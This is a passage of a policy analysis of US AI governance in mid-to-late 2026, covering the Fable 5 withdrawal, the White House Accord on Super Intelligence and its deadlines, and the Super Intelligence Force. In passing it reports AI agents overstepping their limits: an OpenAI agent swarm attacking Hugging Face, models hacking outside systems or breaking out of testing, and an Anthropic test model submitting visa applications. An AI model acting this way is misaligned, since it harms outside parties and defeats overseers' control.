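Conner writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but Anthropic's experience doesn't clearly support this. The company said it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and no objection to releasing the model was reported. If that is right, Anthropic cooperated and the government shut down its model anyway. This is arguably worse for companies than licensing, because with a license Anthropic would at least have known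 beforehand that it could go ahead.

The government's handling of Fable 5 was probably closer to a veto than to licensing. Anthropic didn't need permission to release the model, but it couldn't keep the model on the market once the government objected. The handling of GPT-5.6 was closer to licensing, since the government reportedly approved each early customer. In both cases, the government acted without published criteria, a deadline for a decision or an obvious way for the company to appeal, all of which a normal licensing law would provide.

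Conner and Anthropic both want a more formal process for restricting models. Conner asked Congress to consider letting the president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic objected to the June 12 directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

#### The government as customer

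Jessica Tillipman, who writes about government contracting, described another way for voluntary review to become compulsory. An agency buying AI could give extra credit to companies whose models had been reviewed, and later refuse to consider any others. Contractors would pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that had never signed a government contract.

One precedent is the government's security program for cloud services, which began as guidance to federal agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later became law. Tillipman wrote in June, before the framework existed, and was predicting how agencies would behave. But her argument helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, which both wanted federal business, welcomed an order that could not compel them to do anything.

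### "Biden-style regulation"

The technology industry had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach to AI, but by the end of June some in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

Critics who generally favor light regulation made similar complaints on the record. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor in August that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's team had. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on June 26 that the June order had really created an involuntary preapproval system, and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Since progressives and free-market groups described the policy in similar terms,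 the description is unlikely to be just a partisan attack.

The comparison with Biden is fair for the companies that dealt with both administrations. Biden's reporting duty took some staff time but delayed no launches, and companies could plan for it. Trump's officials kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks and kept GPT-5.6 from most of its customers for almost two. Anthropic learned about Lutnick's rule only when the letter arrived. The ban on new licensing that Sacks had cited to reassure the industry did not protect Anthropic.

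The executives were comparing Biden's rules in a calm period with Trump's conduct in something closer to an emergency. Biden's officials had the same 2018 export control law, and nothing in his order would have stopped them from sending a similar letter. No model as good at hacking as Mythos existed while Biden was president, so nobody knows how his officials would have reacted to one.

Axios reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing the administration to set out how it would review new models. Officials wrote down a process in August and let the companies see it, but they have not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether the government is following it.

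## What Trump said and signed from September to December 2026

### The message to the G20

On September 1 and 2, ministers from the G20 major economies met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to discuss innovation. Beforehand, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press them not to create new organizations to oversee AI development. Curi reported that American officials and executives offered their country's rules as a model, contrasting them with the European Union's stricter ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, credited American progress to "flexible policy frameworks". David Sacks told the ministers by video that he opposed a new regulator because "a thicket of laws" already applied to AI.

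The administration had not settled this question at home. Officials were still debating the industry-run AI regulator that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design. They had also not replaced Biden's rule on exporting chips and models or published their framework for reviewing new models. Sacks objected to any new regulator, though an official could have supported an industry-run body in Washington while opposing new government agencies abroad.

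Kratsios ran the first day of the meeting, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, his rival inside the administration, ran the second. A source told Curi that officials had planned to avoid discussing data centers, which had become a midterm election issue, partly because Chinese representatives were in the audience. Kratsios brought them up anyway in his conversation with Elon Musk. The White House dismissed talk of a rift as "fake news".

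### The posts of September 14

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. His two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him that weekend, and Musk also wanted more government oversight.

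Trump answered on Monday in several social media posts. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that pleased only China, and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!", according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026), an AP report.

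Later that day he called Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was being interviewed on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump told the audience that fears of an AI takeover were a "hoax" and that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu noted that Trump had put these fears in the same category as the Russia investigation and his impeachments (*I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026).

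Trump had political reasons to answer quickly. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and AI investment accounted for a large share of economic growth in his second term. Stocks slipped that morning on the prospect of a slower buildout. Rahm Emanuel, a former Democratic White House chief of staff, had used Amodei's essay to accuse the president of not paying attention.

Some of Trump's allies also doubted that the warnings were sincere. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Vice President JD Vance said that so many AI companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse," a suspicion similar to the one he had voiced in Paris. He also said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, a milder position than calling the danger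 a hoax.

In the posts, Trump refused to slow AI down or write new rules for it, but he did not promise that the government would leave AI companies alone. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. If a strong president is the guardrail, he has to be able to intervene, as Trump's officials did in June when they forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. On this view, the objectionable part of regulation is the rules, which would bind the president as well as the companies.

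### The accord

Fifteen days later, Trump hosted AI executives for lunch at the White House, where they signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the signers as Amodei, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft, which had published its own code of conduct on September 14, did not sign.

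On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Each company promised four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
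- **An internal team** to make sure these controls work and fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor** to assess the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from the team and the auditors, and to see that the company fixes what they find.

The signers also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That promise was plainly a response to the summer's incidents.

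The accord covers more kinds of risk than the June order, which deals only with hacking. Its controls also start earlier, since companies are supposed to monitor a model while they are still training it. But none of the accord's four layers involves the government, so officials depend on what the company and its auditors choose to tell them, whereas they can test a model themselves under the June order.

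Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. House Speaker Mike Johnson more accurately described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text supports both statements, because the signers accepted responsibility for their own technology but added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

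David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told AP that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Senator Mark Warner said Trump was not serious about the risks.

### The December deadlines

The accord was 308 words long and left nearly all the practical details open. On December 3, administration officials met the companies to set some dates. A Reuters report on a White House statement lists them (CNA, 2026). Musk's SpaceX took part in place of xAI.

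| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Form the internal team | December 31, 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | January 31, 2027 |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The companies were therefore supposed to hire their auditors a month before they had to have minimum standards for what the auditors would check. This order may be practical, since an auditor can help write the standards, but an auditor who does so is less independent when judging them. The last date is less firm than the others, because the companies only "will aim" to have their committees meet by then.

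Three months passed between the signing and the first of these deadlines. Robinson had pointed out that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart, so a company could release a new model or two before its first audit under the accord. Still, the dates made a vague pledge something a reporter can check in January by asking each company to name its auditor.

### If a company breaks the accord

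NDTV Profit found that the accord has no penalties for companies that break it and no enforcement mechanism. The text also doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use, so a company could presumably choose a lenient auditor.

Suppose an auditor discovers that a company switched off its monitoring for a week to finish training a model on time. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. If the committee does nothing, none of the four promises requires anyone to tell the government or the public.

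The administration's answer is that other laws would provide the enforcement. Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office and a former Silicon Valley investor, is among the officials who believe that outside audits and direct reports to boards carry severe consequences under securities law, Curi reported. The idea has some merit, because once an auditor has put a warning in writing, directors can't easily claim that they didn't know, and investors who were told that all was well may have grounds to sue.

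But securities law protects people who buy shares, and does little for a hospital whose records an AI agent has stolen. It also mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company can reduce its legal risk by disclosing the danger. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus already warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was further from a public offering, because Altman had said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions".

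Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's new AI task force, said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would enforce the law against AI wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it might have a case against a company that advertised independent audits but never hired an auditor, though its case would be much weaker against a company that quietly ignored its auditor's advice.

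Companies probably most fear that Commerce will again use export controls to take a model off the market, a penalty that doesn't come from the accord's text. The Pentagon's Emil Michael has threatened this. Because the president has that power, companies have more than a moral reason to keep their promises to him. But a company can't know which broken promise would provoke him, and he could overlook a serious breach by a friend.

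### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September 29 event, Trump also said he planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The task force he announced on October 4 may have developed from that plan. He called it the Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had just ordered the government to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence".

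Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the task force's four leaders as Clayton, Kupor, Michael and Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that Vance, Bessent, Sacks and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and has no background in the technology industry.

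Trump told the group to work with consumers, critical infrastructure providers, AI companies and religious organizations. Most signers of the Bannon letter were church leaders, so religious organizations were reasonable to court before an election.

#### Its limit on regulation

The task force's charter commits it to planning for threats from AI "while preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", according to Arab News' *White House AI task force will prevent ‘overregulation’*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Vance and Sacks had long argued against AI safety rules on these grounds.

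The charter also asks for ways to improve the government's response "under existing authorities". This suggests that the group isn't expected to ask Congress for new powers, though the charter doesn't forbid it. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies, and that rigid legislation could quickly become obsolete.

Clayton thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he compared the task to the early days of flying, when America "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The comparison doesn't help his case much, because the government certifies new airliners before they may carry passengers, which is the kind of licensing that Trump's June order disclaimed.

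The group's 120 days began on October 15, when it held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, so its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around February 12, 2027. The recommendations will go to a president who dislikes AI regulation, while Democrats, who will control Congress by then, decide whether to write their own.

The task force's members didn't discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. They instead commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks co-chairs. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton said Sacks would lead it. A month earlier, Sacks had suggested that the alarm about AI was a psyop, so people who share that alarm have little reason to trust his study.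 But his allies will find it hard to dismiss any danger he concludes is real.

#### Its demand for incident reports

In the week of that meeting, the task force's leaders took a stricter line, warning AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

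OpenAI and other companies had often taken weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of testing, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out. The task force assigned Michael to design a system for AI developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

By November 12, he was describing progress on national standards for such reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also discussed how banks, power companies and other critical businesses could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Part of this plan depended on Congress, because a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December.

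Biden required companies to report planned training and safety tests, while Michael's system will collect reports of what has already gone wrong. Michael's system may prove more useful day to day, because an actual break-in is better evidence than a test. But the government will get that evidence only after a break-in, and the task force has not announced any penalty for a company that fails to report one.

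### Bessent, Sacks and the departure of Wiles

Trump's advisers were still divided over oversight. In October Curi described Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as working behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary model reviews. Sacks and Michael worried that new regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor said there was "no daylight" between Trump and anyone else on the need to win the AI race. Even if so, the advisers disagreed about whether reviews would help or hinder that effort.

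The two camps were closer than they had been in May. In an interview published on October 3, Bessent called AI leaders' talk of existential risk alarmist and urged the industry to police itself. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," he said, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. He was no longer an obvious ally for anyone who wanted a law. But he had always worried mainly about attacks on banks, so wanting the government to test models for hacking was consistent with thinking Amodei was exaggerating.

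Michael also does not fit neatly into Curi's division. He is wary of regulation, yet he threatened to use export controls on uncooperative companies and is building the incident reporting system. He seems to object more to rules that slow companies down than to government power over them.

The task force gave Sacks and Michael more to do than it gave their opponents. Michael helped lead it and Sacks ran its risk study, while Bessent was only a member. Among those opponents, Wiles had the strongest position because the group reported to her and Trump.

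She did not keep it for long. Wiles gave Trump her resignation on November 5, two days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterms, according to KSL's *Stephen Miller to replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff* (2026). The White House (2026) announced the next day that Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff for policy, would succeed her. In *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller*, Pantazi, Caputo and Walker (2026) thought the choice could signal a change of strategy, though on the Iran war and immigration.

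None of these accounts connects her departure to AI, but the June order lost one of its two main backers when she left. Miller built his career on immigration, and it is unclear what he thinks of model reviews or whether he would spend time defending a voluntary testing program. KSL's report says he has a deep understanding of executive power and predicts a burst of executive actions. He also helped bring about a decision to suspend Microsoft and other companies from a green card program, so he is evidently willing to upset the technology industry.

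After losing an ally, Bessent won the next argument, which was over chips. Chinese companies could get around export controls by remotely using American chips in data centers outside China. In mid-November, hours before Bessent left for Asia with Trump, the administration issued a rule restricting this access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Overseas data centers serving customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba would have to identify who was really using the chips. Sales to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, would need additional licenses because of the risk of smuggling. Bessent had pushed for such action for months, while Lutnick, whose department writes these rules, had wanted something milder. Trump had loosened controls on chip exports for most of 2025, so the rule was a clear move toward tighter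 control. He was still reluctant to choose between his advisers, telling reporters, "You can't say either is wrong or right."

### Did Trump return to deregulation?

The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that, after the June order's plan for government scrutiny, the White House "apparently went in the other direction" by endorsing self-policing. An AP reporter wrote that the nation was "further from governing AI systems than it was a few years ago".

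Plenty of evidence supports this reading. The heads of leading AI companies asked for government oversight, and Trump answered with a pledge that had no penalties. His task force had instructions to prevent overregulation. Neither the accord nor the task force's announced plans included the regulator that Bessent had helped design.

But the reviews of new models continued at least into October, and nothing Trump signed that fall revoked the June order. AP's comparison is fair if it is about binding law, but it is a less fair description of what companies faced after the withdrawal of Fable 5.

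Trump cited America's lead over China when he refused to sign the May draft, and he made the same argument in September, more emphatically and with capital letters. In between, he signed the June order. The other reading, that only his words changed while his government carried on as before, is closer to the truth, but it exaggerates how much his words changed.

In September, Trump was also responding to Amodei's wish for companies to slow down, which is a separate issue from testing. He had never been close to agreeing to a slowdown. Testing a model for hacking ability doesn't require believing in a robot takeover or letting China catch up, so Trump could call the takeover a hoax and let Commerce test models without contradicting himself.

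Whether the reviews will last is harder to judge. They rest on a voluntary process and an unpublished framework, so officials could let them lapse without announcing it. The best evidence that the reviews were continuing comes from Curi's unnamed sources in early October, a month before Wiles resigned. The companies, at least, have good reason to keep submitting their models while Commerce can still do to them what it did to Anthropic in June.
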